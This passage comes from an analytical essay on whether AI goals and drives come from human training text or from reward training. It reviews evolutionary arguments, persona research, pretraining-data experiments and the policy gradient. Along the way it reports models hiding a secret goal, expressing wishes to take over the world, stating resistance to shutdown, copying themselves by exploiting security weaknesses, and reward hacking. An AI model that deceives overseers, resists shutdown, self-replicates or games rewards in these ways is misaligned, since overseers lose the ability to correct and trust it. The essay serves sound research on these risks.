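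Boudry and Friederich therefore think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI meets the broad definition, which includes breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

Boudry and Friederich compare evolution in the wild with AI development using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces". Populations can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, such as how accurately individuals copy themselves, whether small changes have small effects on success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Animals in the wild are a central case. AI development is less Darwinian because ideas pass freely between competing lineages and designers can make large changes at once. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people choose, with some foresight,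 which AI systems to develop and release.

One test of domestication is whether humans control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. AI systems have been fully domesticated so far, because people decide which ones to build and copy. For example, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild.

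Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Some breeders want aggressive dogs, and an army might select the most lethal AI. Competition could also lead companies to produce systems that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply that commercial aviation and nuclear power became safer despite competition, because customers and regulators demanded safety. They acknowledge that AI has many more uses than a reactor, and therefore many more ways to go wrong, and that engineers understand less about how it works. Plant breeders had a similar problem before anyone understood genetics, and some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

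Selection by people works less well if a system can hide the traits they want to remove. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system must already be selfish to have a motive for hiding its selfishness, so deception can't explain where selfishness came from. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it doesn't rule out other origins. If reward training gave a system an unintended goal, deception could help that goal survive later testing. Boudry and Friederich also set aside instrumental convergence, so their argument can't show that AI systems will have no drives.

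Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money, they would have "gone feral", and natural selection could make them dangerous. Boudry and Friederich doubt that such selection would remain blind for long, because highly intelligent systems might plan their own successors. Those plans would still serve some goal, but not necessarily one that people chose.

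### The 2026 dispute over evolvable AI

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about "evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose what to select and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, accepted the distinction but thought they had exaggerated how close AI is to an ecosystem scenario.

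Tierra is a closed computer environment in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Over many generations, without anybody choosing the winners, it produced parasites, parasites that lived off other parasites, deception and evolutionary arms races. The programs did not learn any of this from human text, and nobody rewarded them for it. They were nowhere near intelligent, but Tierra is good evidence that selfish behaviour in software doesn't require human data.

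The Darwin Gödel Machine improves coding agents by picking one from an archive, using a language model to write a modified version and testing the new agent on coding problems. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such methods are moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry considers this breeding, because people choose the tests that largely determine which agents have successors. He seems to be right about the system as described, since an agent gains descendants by writing better code, and evading human control doesn't help it.

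Müller and his co-authors object that domestic animals are a misleading comparison. Breeders selected for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect how easily people can control an animal. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people control animals largely because people are cleverer. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But chess programs are a poor test because they can act only on the board and couldn't resist their operators whatever they were trying to do. A system that can run commands on a computer has more options.

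The critics also point out that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Hobbyists, criminals and social media platforms may select for different traits, including some that the original developer tried to remove. Boudry compares them to the thousands of farmers who bred medieval crops without a central plan. He argues that this is still breeding, and that the breeders' different preferences make it less likely that every system will become selfish in the same way. He accepts that some of them could do serious harm.

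Boudry also expects that AI systems will probably go feral, either by accident or because somebody releases them deliberately. Attempts to remove them would favour the copies that were best at escaping, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects the result to resemble the long contest between computer viruses and security software, which has never led to catastrophe.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, doubt that breeding is as reliable as Boudry suggests. They argue that because people can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which systems exploited security weaknesses to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but say such abilities could allow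 uncontrolled evolution to begin.

In response, Boudry points out that dog breeders also judged animals by outward traits, without knowing anything about genes. He argues that the deception seen in language models differs from deception in nature. A moth's misleading wing pattern helps to spread the genes that produce it. Nothing comparable happens when a deployed model deceives someone, because the model's future copies don't depend on whether the deception succeeds. Even so, he supports banning the release of self-replicating agents.

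The two sides therefore agree that blind selection could give AI systems dangerous drives, and disagree mainly about how soon it might start. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators have no measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve. Human training data has little direct bearing on such selection, though a system that had never read human text might struggle to copy itself onto computers whose manuals and error messages are in English. Once programs are copying themselves and competing, removing human data won't stop selection.

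### Bodies with something at stake

Other thinkers would deny that evolving software really wanted anything unless it also had something to lose. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) bases its account on autopoiesis, or self-production, a concept that the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced. A living cell continually makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. It needs energy and materials to do so, and dies if the process stops. Some things are therefore good for the cell and others bad, whether or not anyone judges them so.

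Natural selection has given organisms ways to tell harmful things from safe ones before it is too late. For example, an animal can spit out a bitter berry without first learning whether it is poisonous. Organisms also have to keep many internal conditions, such as temperature and hydration, within safe limits, which is called homeostasis. On this account, an animal's wants grew out of the continual work of staying alive.

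AI systems produce answers, but they do not produce or maintain themselves. If the power fails in a data centre, a language model does nothing to restore it, so the staff must. Heylighen concludes that current AI has "acquired preferences" from its training but no "inherent values".

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo takes a similar position in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). He thinks an artificial system could care about its survival if it had the right kind of body. The body's parts would have to depend on each other and on the outside world, with no guarantee that they would keep working, but the body wouldn't have to look human.

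Di Paolo imagines a robot whose skills fade unless it practises them, but which can overheat when it does. It would have to balance losing its skills against overheating, and it might ask to put off a job until tomorrow. Nothing a language model writes can damage it, most clearly when the model is deployed with fixed weights. During reinforcement learning, a model's outputs affect how the algorithm changes its weights, but the model still doesn't have to keep itself from breaking down.

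Di Paolo says that survival has to be a system's most basic concern. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton disagrees. He says in the same article that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

Di Paolo may be right about what it takes to really care about something, since it is hard to see how anything could be good or bad for a system with nothing to lose. But such a system could still act to keep itself running, for the reason Hinton gives. A chess program plays to win even though it has no body to maintain. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who rejects Hinton's argument, told Quanta Magazine that AI systems with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

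Heylighen goes further and concludes that people needn't worry about AI wanting to dominate them. AI's lack of a self-maintaining body doesn't establish this, because a system without inherent values could still behave as if it had them. His other argument, that people select AI for usefulness and this makes it submissive, is a version of the domestication argument and has the same limits.

Human data makes little difference to whether a machine cares about what happens to it. On Di Paolo's account, his robot would care even if it learned entirely by practice, whereas a language model trained on everything people have written would not.

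Heylighen thinks language models can tell what is relevant because they absorbed human values along with knowledge from human text. An intelligence without values would face the frame problem, because it would have far too many possibilities to consider and no way to tell which mattered. AlphaZero avoids this because the rules of the game and the reward narrow its choices. If Heylighen is right about the world outside games, a model with no values wouldn't be superintelligent.

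### Where a first desire could come from

Jebari and Lundborg (2020) argue in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* that a machine might never acquire broad goals of its own. In their view, an agent can gain new beliefs by learning, but new desires only from desires it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.

Jebari and Lundborg also distinguish desires by how widely they apply. A "productive" desire can direct behaviour in many contexts. For example, a desire for money might lead someone to study medicine, open a shop or rob a bank, whereas a desire to win at Go only guides how someone plays Go. They argue that a productive desire can't be derived from unproductive ones, so a program like AlphaZero couldn't turn itself into a general agent simply by getting better at what it does.

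A superintelligence that started without desires and learned nothing from people could still come to want things through training. If every desire came from an earlier one, no agent could ever have had a first desire, so at some point a desire must come from a change to the system itself. Training makes such changes. A network that learns to play StarCraft II by reinforcement learning can start with random weights and no aim, and end up steering reliably towards victory without having to reason its way there from an earlier desire.

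Whether a reward function counts as an outside influence depends on what we include in the agent. If the agent is only the network, the reward function is an outside influence written by a programmer, the kind that Jebari and Lundborg say can create desires. If the agent also includes the training algorithm, the new desire comes from inside, which their argument doesn't allow for. In both cases, a network can acquire an aim without human data, though it may not be the aim the programmer intended.

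Their conclusion about AlphaZero still seems right. More games of Go won't give it an interest in money, because nothing on the board or in the reward is connected to money. But a program confined to board games isn't a superintelligence. To surpass people in nearly every intellectual field, a system trained without human data would have to practise on an enormous range of problems and be rewarded for solving them. That training might produce one broad desire, many narrow ones, or skills that the system uses only on request. We can't tell which from an argument about what AlphaZero could become on its own.

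Reinforcement learning also complicates the premise that AI systems never went through selection. Heylighen cites the psychologist B. F. Skinner's idea of "selection by consequences", which holds that trial-and-error learning resembles evolution. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm selects among ways of acting by their score instead of by survival.

Boudry says that a desire for self-preservation or dominance must either be programmed directly or result from thousands of generations of blind selection. Reward training fits neither description, because programmers write the reward but not the behaviour that earns it, and the network doesn't have to survive or reproduce. If acting to stay switched on helped a system score well, training could strengthen that behaviour even in a system with no evolutionary history and no training on text about death.

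## What models learn about wanting from human text

The claim's first premise is that the wants current models show come from human data. Pretraining doesn't reward a network for pursuing anything, so any wants a model gets from pretraining probably come from what the text describes.

### Why prediction does not reward goals

During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights θ to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For a document of T tokens, the loss is:

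L(θ) = −(1/T) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})]

Each x is a token, and p(x₃ | x₁, x₂), for example, is the probability that the network with weights θ gives to the third token, given the first two. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A correct token that the network gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total before averaging, while one it gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

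Suppose a document reads "The cat sat on the mat", and the network's top prediction after "The cat" is "slept". The network still has to predict what follows "The cat sat", because its prediction never enters the text.

Pretraining is consequence-blind, meaning that it doesn't reward an output for its effects on what comes next. The training text is fixed, so a prediction at one point can't change the tokens that come later. Training therefore never strengthens the trick of writing the same word over and over to make later text easier to predict. It can, however, shape the network's internal calculations at an early token so that they help predict later ones.

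The same reasoning applies to power and survival. More computers might help a network predict text, but no prediction made during pretraining obtains a computer or keeps the network running, so the training algorithm has no such success to reinforce. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the algorithm can reinforce an action because of its consequences.

The pseudonymous writer janus calls models trained on prediction "simulators" and argues that consequence-blindness should rule out most kinds of instrumental convergence. A simulator can still portray someone who seeks power, much as a novelist can write a convincing murderer. If a document opens with a dictator's speech, a good prediction of the rest will sound like a dictator.

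This can happen even when the data don't come from people. Janus's definition, which a reader quotes in the LessWrong discussion *GPTs are not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors*, covers models that predict pixels or game states as well as language. A network that predicted only the cellular automata described earlier would simulate grids that contain no agents. But a network that predicted the moves in AlphaZero's games would learn to continue the play of a system that tries to win, even though no human played those games. Removing human data therefore removes this source of wanting only if the remaining data don't record other goal-directed behaviour.

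### The characters in the text

In Marks and colleagues' persona selection model of AI assistants, pretraining teaches a network to portray many personas, which are characters with fairly stable traits, values and ways of speaking. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. It then makes sense to ask what the Assistant wants, just as we might ask what a character in a novel wants, but this doesn't settle whether the network wants anything.

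Some of what assistants write is hard to explain unless they learned it from human text. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Probably no one rewarded these models for claiming to have bodies, but people write this way all the time.

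Models can also pick up goals from human text. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private line of reasoning, in which it warned itself not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips" and then planned how to hide this goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made paperclips famous with a thought experiment about a superintelligence that turns everything into them. Marks and colleagues find it "extremely implausible" that anything in Claude's later training encouraged a paperclip goal, and think the network produced a typical secret goal for an AI character. That seems right, but the researchers had already written that there was a secret goal, so the experiment doesn't show whether Claude would pursue paperclips unprompted.

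A more worrying case is emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and the models began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. According to the persona selection model, this happens because a malicious character would secretly sabotage someone's code, so the training makes malice in general more likely. When the researchers changed the requests to ask openly for insecure code, the broader malice did not appear. The explanation predicts this result, since a helpful character might well write insecure code for someone who asked for it.

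Studies of networks' internal activity further support the idea that later training works with characters the network has already learned. A study of GPT-4o found an internal feature that strongly controlled emergent misalignment and was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits. In the open model OLMo-3, these patterns had formed within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and most could still steer the model's behaviour after all its later training. That study covered only four traits.

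Drexler's essay for AI Prospects uses the term "mimicry channel" for the way models pick up goal-directed behaviour from human text. He argues that patterns learned this way appear only in some contexts and are easier to change than an animal's drives. Emergent misalignment suggests that they can indeed change easily, though in that case narrow training changed them for the worse.

### Early evidence from base models

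If human text supplies wants, base models should show some before any reward training. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that they do, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They used language models to write 154 sets of test questions, and human checkers agreed with 90 to 100 per cent of the answer labels. In one question, a company plans to switch off and rebuild an AI that has been crashing, and the AI may lose its memories. The model must pick an answer saying whether it feels fine about the plan.

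Perez and colleagues found that base models tended to choose answers that favoured instrumental goals such as self-preservation, and that this tendency grew with model size in models of up to 52 billion weights. They concluded that the models had learned instrumental reasoning from human writing. Hubinger, a co-author, called the results some of the most concrete evidence then available that models were becoming more agentic as they grew.

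However, the base models' preferences were usually weak. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings determine the reward, strengthened several of them, including the stated desire to avoid being shut down. The trained model's answers often gave the reason that it couldn't be helpful if somebody switched it off. These results only partly fit the first premise, because reward training also contributed to the preferences. But the ratings were human data too, so the experiment doesn't show what reward training would have done without people.

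Choosing an answer is also much easier than acting on it. Perez and colleagues had no comparison model trained without text about machines resisting shutdown. Two groups have since trained models for this kind of comparison.

### Removing and adding text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models that differed mainly in their training data about AI. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a list of terms to remove documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human characters negatively, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They replaced the removed documents, about 9 per cent of the main training data, with more of the remaining text.

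The other two models were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents that made up about 1 per cent of their training data. The synthetic documents included news reports, research papers and science fiction. In one model's documents, AI systems in difficult situations misbehaved, and in the other's they behaved well.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The bad option in each question would help with many different goals, for example by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations from the questions based on articles, but not those based on textbooks. The base models chose the bad option this often:

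| What the model read | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI therefore reduced the choices that looked like a drive for survival or power, as the first premise predicts. But a model that guessed would choose the bad option half the time, so 45 per cent is closer to having no preference than to wanting power. The filtered model still chose the bad option in 31 per cent of cases. Its training text included plenty about ambitious and frightened people, which may explain those choices, but some questions may also have been hard for it. The experiment can't separate these causes, because all four models learned from an enormous amount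 of human writing.

Adding stories of good behaviour had a much larger effect than filtering. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had not learned about the dangers the questions describe. Many of the added stories showed an AI considering a bad action and explaining why it chose a different one. A model trained on no text about AI has no examples of AI behaviour to follow, good or bad.

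All four models then received the same further training on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad option on 34 per cent of the article questions, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on stories of good behaviour, so the difference between them had lasted. The effect of the stories of bad behaviour did not last, and the model trained on them now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues think that clear examples of bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to suppress in later training.

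These results support Drexler's view that developers can change what models learn by imitation. About 1 per cent of the training data was enough to reduce the bad choices from 45 to 9 per cent. But the models were too small for long tasks, and answers to two-option questions are weak evidence of what a model would do with tools and several days to work. The later training also left out reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind of training that a model without human data would depend on.

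### Teaching values from the first token

The timing of such text may matter too. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added comments to about a tenth of their models' training documents. Each comment gave a first-person view of the document up to that point, based on a written set of values called a constitution. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about half a per cent of the training text. One model was trained on them throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only near the end.

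After giving the models identical further training, the researchers tested them on moral dilemmas unlike anything that training had targeted. In one, an AI discovers that a trial of a life-saving drug contains fabricated results and must decide whether to report them. Among models with three billion weights, the one trained on the comments from the start did about 18 percentage points better at avoiding the risky option than one never trained on them. Training on the comments only near the end gave no such improvement, nor did removing harmful documents from the training text. With smaller models and less training data, the gain was only about 2 points.

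Training on the comments from the start also led models to rank truthfulness and justice highest, while the other models ranked learning and creativity highest. Comments in the third person barely improved a small model's ability to follow the constitution, so it may matter that the training text expresses values in the voice the model will later use.

To test whether the values came from pretraining, Minder and colleagues removed from the later training data every example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model exposed to the article only in pretraining still cited it, at about a fifth of its usual rate on average, while a model trained without the comments never did.

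They also trained the finished models further on chemistry lessons. This weakened the values in every model, but they stayed stronger in the models that had read the comments from the start. Refusals weakened far more. In one test, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded about 2 per cent of the time before the chemistry lessons and between 20 and 60 per cent afterwards, depending on the model. Mixing in a few of the old safety examples prevented most of the damage.

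Tice and colleagues had found less benefit from starting early. Adding their stories only in the last 1 per cent of base model training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After later training, the models made bad choices 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent when the stories were added throughout. The two studies may differ because Tice and colleagues' stories closely matched many of the test questions, while Minder and colleagues used dilemmas that the comments had not prepared the models for. Text added late may be enough to teach a model the right answer in familiar situations without changing much else.

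Some learned patterns disappear after a little unrelated training, but others partly survive it, so Drexler's claim that they are easy to change seems too simple. Minder and colleagues don't know whether the values they taught their models would survive reinforcement learning, and they note that some companies now use about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

### What else would disappear with human text

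Both groups kept nearly all human writing. Removing all of it would eliminate stories about HAL 9000, but also everything people have written about honesty, keeping promises and looking after each other.

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that present language models aren't ruthless by default because they get nearly all their abilities from imitating people, who aren't ruthless by default either. By "ruthless" he means willing to lie, cheat and steal whenever it's advantageous, with no concern for who gets hurt. He thinks evolution restrained people by giving them social instincts, and that language models, which have no such instincts, learn restraint from what people write. He doesn't expect this restraint to extend to a superintelligence, because he doubts that imitation can produce one.

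Heylighen also thinks human text makes models safer, because it contains many values. When someone asks a model how to deal with climate change, it usually describes several approaches and the concerns behind them. He compares this to a person who wants to eat but also wants to lose weight. When several values compete, each limits how far the system will go to pursue the others. A language model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible won't propose using human flesh, because almost nothing in its training text would make that a plausible next step.

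Heylighen allows one possible exception, text about the paperclip thought experiment. Claude Opus 4's secret goal shows that the exception is bigger than he suggests. Whether a continuation is plausible also depends on the preceding text. People usually write that killing innocent people is wrong, but a different view may be a more plausible continuation of a murderer's diary. Human text therefore makes decent behaviour common without ruling out cruelty.

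A model trained with no human text would not pick up human cruelty or decency. If nothing else gave it goals, it wouldn't need restraint. If reward training gave it a goal, no human norms would limit how it pursued that goal unless the designers had put them into the reward. AlphaZero will sacrifice chess pieces to win, which harms no one. A system that treated everything outside its reward as expendable would be dangerous if it could act on the world.

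Removing human text would also make a model harder to inspect. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in current models to have familiar causes, such as ambition or resentment. Researchers can look for these causes in a model by giving it writing about deceitful or resentful people and recording which internal patterns activate. They couldn't do this with a system that had never learned to read, and its internal patterns might not match any human concept.

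### Whether predicting people means thinking like them

Byrnes and Heylighen both assume that a network trained to predict people becomes somewhat like them. Yudkowsky (2023) disagrees in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, because predicting a text can require much more ability than writing it.

Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to make it. The writer could easily produce the list by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. To predict the primes, a network would have to factor each number, which is extremely hard for large numbers. The results section of a scientific paper presents a similar problem, since the researchers only had to report what happened and the network has to predict it.

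Predicting mistakes is different from making them. An actress who knows someone well enough to foresee every error in their speech could play them perfectly without being prone to those errors herself. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if networks trained to predict human text ended up thinking like people.

Readers disputed that last step. One pointed out that the essay shows only that the training task is prediction, and that the task doesn't determine what kind of system the network becomes. Another objected to Yudkowsky's statement that the task is "harder than being an actual human", because many things people try to do have no upper limit of difficulty either. Neither objection refutes the narrower point that the loss keeps falling as predictions improve, so training still rewards improvement after a network reaches human ability.

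If Yudkowsky is right, a polite assistant might be a performance by something very unlike a polite person. Marks and colleagues describe two ways to picture the network behind the Assistant. In one, the network is a monster in a friendly mask, which plays the Assistant for its own reasons. In the other, it is more like an operating system, which runs the Assistant without having any aims. They don't know which picture is more accurate, and they leave open the possibility that a network could have some agency outside its characters.

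Yudkowsky's argument makes the monster easier to imagine, but it doesn't explain where the monster's aims would come from. However difficult prediction gets, it remains consequence-blind, because training scores the network only on the probability it gave to the next token. The argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that human text makes a network decent in the way people can be than to think that prediction makes it want things.

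## How training on reward produces goal-directed behaviour

Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning can make an action more likely because of a reward that comes many steps later, even if the action brought no immediate reward. A system can acquire aims this way without learning from anyone who had them.

### The policy gradient

A policy gradient is a rule for adjusting a network's weights so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, set out a standard version. With a step size α added, it is:

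Δθ = α × Σₜ [∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ; θ) × (Rₜ − Vₜ)]

- θ stands for the network's weights, and Δθ is the change to them after an episode.
- α is a small number that controls how far the weights move.
- aₜ is the action the agent took at step t, and hₜ summarises what it had observed up to then.
- π(aₜ | hₜ; θ) is the probability that the policy gave to that action.
- ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more probable.
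- Rₜ is the return, the sum of all rewards from step t to the end of the episode.
- Vₜ is the baseline, a prediction of the return that the system learns from earlier episodes.
- Σₜ adds up the results for every step.

Training makes an action more probable if the return that follows it, Rₜ, is higher than the predicted return, Vₜ, and less probable if it is lower. Rₜ includes every later reward in the episode, so an action gets credit for the later rewards it makes possible.

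Suppose an agent earns 1 for opening a door and nothing for anything else. If it fetches a key first, it gets the door open 80 per cent of the time. Without the key it succeeds 10 per cent of the time, when the door happens to be unlocked. At first the agent acts at random and fetches the key in half its episodes, so its average return is:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

Episodes in which the agent fetches the key return 0.8 on average, while those in which it goes straight to the door return 0.1. The baseline is 0.45, so training reinforces fetching the key and discourages going straight to the door. The agent learns to fetch the key even though fetching it gives no reward in itself.

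The size of the change is easy to calculate if a single weight θ sets the probability of fetching the key, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). θ starts at 0, so p starts at 0.5. ∇ log π is then 0.5 when the agent fetches the key and −0.5 when it doesn't, so the average update is 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 in both cases. With a step size of 1, this raises p to about 0.54. But if the agent fetches the key and still fails, the update is 0.5 × (0 − 0.45) = −0.225, which makes fetching slightly less likely. Training needs many episodes because only the average update reliably makes fetching more likely.

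This calculation uses no human data. The actions are the agent's own, the observations come from the simulated room, and the baseline comes from the agent's earlier returns. Someone had to set a reward of 1 for opening the door, but the agent was never shown a key or a person using one.

If training rewards a policy for finding a key, and the key lies in a different place each time, no fixed series of movements will reliably reach it. Training then favours policies that find the key wherever it is and go round obstacles, which is agency in the behavioural sense.

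### How far ahead training can reach

The return, Rₜ, only includes rewards up to the end of the episode. If the agent picks up a key in one episode but can't use it to open a door until the next, Rₜ leaves out the reward for opening the door, so picking up the key gets no credit for it.

Developers often also discount later rewards, which makes the updates less noisy. The return becomes:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

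Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward two steps away is multiplied by 0.9² = 0.81, and a reward twenty steps away by about 0.12.

Discounting can change what the agent learns to do as well as how fast it learns. Fetching the key raises the chance of opening the door by 0.7. If the door is two steps away, fetching the key is worth 0.7 × 0.9², or about 0.57. If the door is twenty steps away, it is worth about 0.09. Suppose the agent could instead pick up a coin worth 0.2 immediately, but has time for only one. It would learn to fetch the key when the door is near and take the coin when the door is far away.

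Hung and colleagues measure the reach of a discount factor γ as 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Discounting reduces a reward that far away to a little over a third of its value. They conclude that an agent's behaviour can adapt only to consequences within a small multiple of this distance.

Unrelated rewards can also make it hard for an agent to learn the value of an early action. Researchers have built a version of the key example called Key-to-Door. The agent passes through a room with a key, then a room of apples that give immediate rewards, then a room with a door that gives a reward of 5 if the agent has the key. In *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021), a standard agent learned to collect the apples but not to pick up the key consistently. A modified agent, which learned to connect events with much later rewards, did both.

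Hung and colleagues found something similar with an agent that had to look for a coloured square, spend thirty seconds collecting apples and then choose the matching colour. When the apples gave no reward, agents with γ close enough to 1 learned to look for the square. When each apple was worth one point, they learned more slowly. When the total from the apples varied enough, performance collapsed, because differences in the number of apples obscured the effect of finding the square on the agent's reward.

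These limits depend on choices that developers can change, and discounting matters less for current language models. According to *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, developers normally give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode, so every action in the episode has the same return. Training can then credit the first step of a long task as fully as the last, though it may still take a great many episodes to identify which steps helped.

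### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes simulated agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek against each other, with no human games to copy. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. An agent could move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only its own team could unlock it. The hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and -1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite, and neither team received a reward for touching a box or ramp.

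The agents learned to use the objects in this order:

1. Seekers chased hiders, and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them to make shelters.
3. After another 75 million, seekers moved ramps up to the shelters and jumped in.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building a shelter.
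5. After 380 million games in all, seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter. The simulation allowed this because an agent could push itself along while holding the box beneath it.
6. Hiders locked every box before building their shelter.

The researchers had expected the fourth strategy, locking the ramps, to be the last. Like fetching the key, locking a ramp earns nothing itself but leads to a higher return later. The hiders did much of this during the first 96 of the game's 240 steps, when the seekers couldn't move and nobody could score. With γ at 0.998, a reward 96 steps away still counted for about 83 per cent of its value, compared with about 0.004 per cent if γ had been 0.9.

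In a variant of the game, the seekers earned reward by collecting food and the hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. Two hiders learned to push the seekers into a corner before the seekers could move, while a third brought a box to help shut them in. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a wall round the food. The hiders had never seen anyone imprisoned, but they learned to trap the seekers because trapped seekers ate less food, which meant the hiders lost less reward.

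Variety in the games also mattered. In the main game, the researchers changed the number of agents, the boxes, the walls and the starting positions from one round to the next. When they fixed all of these and removed the walls, only two of the six stages appeared. In a narrow set of tasks, a general skill, such as moving a ramp out of reach, outperforms a simple habit less often.

The hide-and-seek experiment is strong evidence that reward alone can produce planning-like behaviour, such as seizing useful objects and disabling opponents, but much weaker evidence that it produces a drive to do these things. Every object the hiders locked could have helped the seekers, so we can't tell whether the hiders would have kept locking objects once it stopped being useful.

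Baker and colleagues also retrained the agents on five new tasks. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster than agents starting from scratch on three of them, but slightly more slowly on building a shelter round a cylinder. If they had acquired a broad tendency to build shelters, it would probably have helped with that task. However, the test measured how fast the agents learned, not what they sought, and the researchers had reset the last layer of each network beforehand.

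The agents also exploited faults in the simulation. Some hiders ran out of the play area while shielding themselves with boxes, although the rules set a penalty of 10 for going too far. This is reward hacking, in which a system obtains the reward without doing the task its designers intended. Riding on boxes is a less clear case, because the seekers did find the hiders, but by a method nobody had meant to allow.

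Reward hacking therefore doesn't require human text about cheating. Training reinforces any actions that lead to a high return, including those that exploit a fault in the rules. The agents' hacks show that programmers can't predict what a system will do from what they meant to reward. They are not evidence that the agents wanted to deceive anyone, because the agents needed no concept of a rule or a designer to find them.

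### Single answers and long tasks

A mathematics problem with one checkable answer gives a language model little to take control of. Early in its reasoning, the model might rewrite an equation in a simpler form. That step earns no reward by itself, but training reinforces it because correct answers tend to follow. The model may also learn to check its work or abandon a method that is failing. These steps are all directed towards a correct answer, but they consist of writing more text, and their effects end when a program marks the answer.

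A model that spends several hours repairing a large piece of software makes changes that last from one step to the next. It may need permission to use a server, enough disk space to run the tests, and notes about what it has already tried. It also has to keep other programs from interrupting the work. Each of these has the same role as the key, and training the model with a reward for the finished repair will reinforce the steps that secure them.

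"Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" can mean training on separate problems or training on long simulated projects. Both can use the same formula, but a theorem prover that practises on separate problems has few occasions to learn anything like acquiring resources, while a system that practises on months of simulated research or business has many. If the same resources help in most of that system's tasks, training could produce a general habit of acquiring them rather than a separate habit for each task. Neither case depends on human data.

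Removing human data may even lead developers to train on longer tasks, because a system that can't read about the world has to learn about it by acting.

### Reward and goal

Training a system on reward doesn't necessarily make it want reward. Drexler points out that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play, and the policy gradient supports his point. The return includes only rewards received after an episode has started. Developers decide how many episodes there will be, and no move in one game brings about another, so training never reinforces a move because it led to more games.

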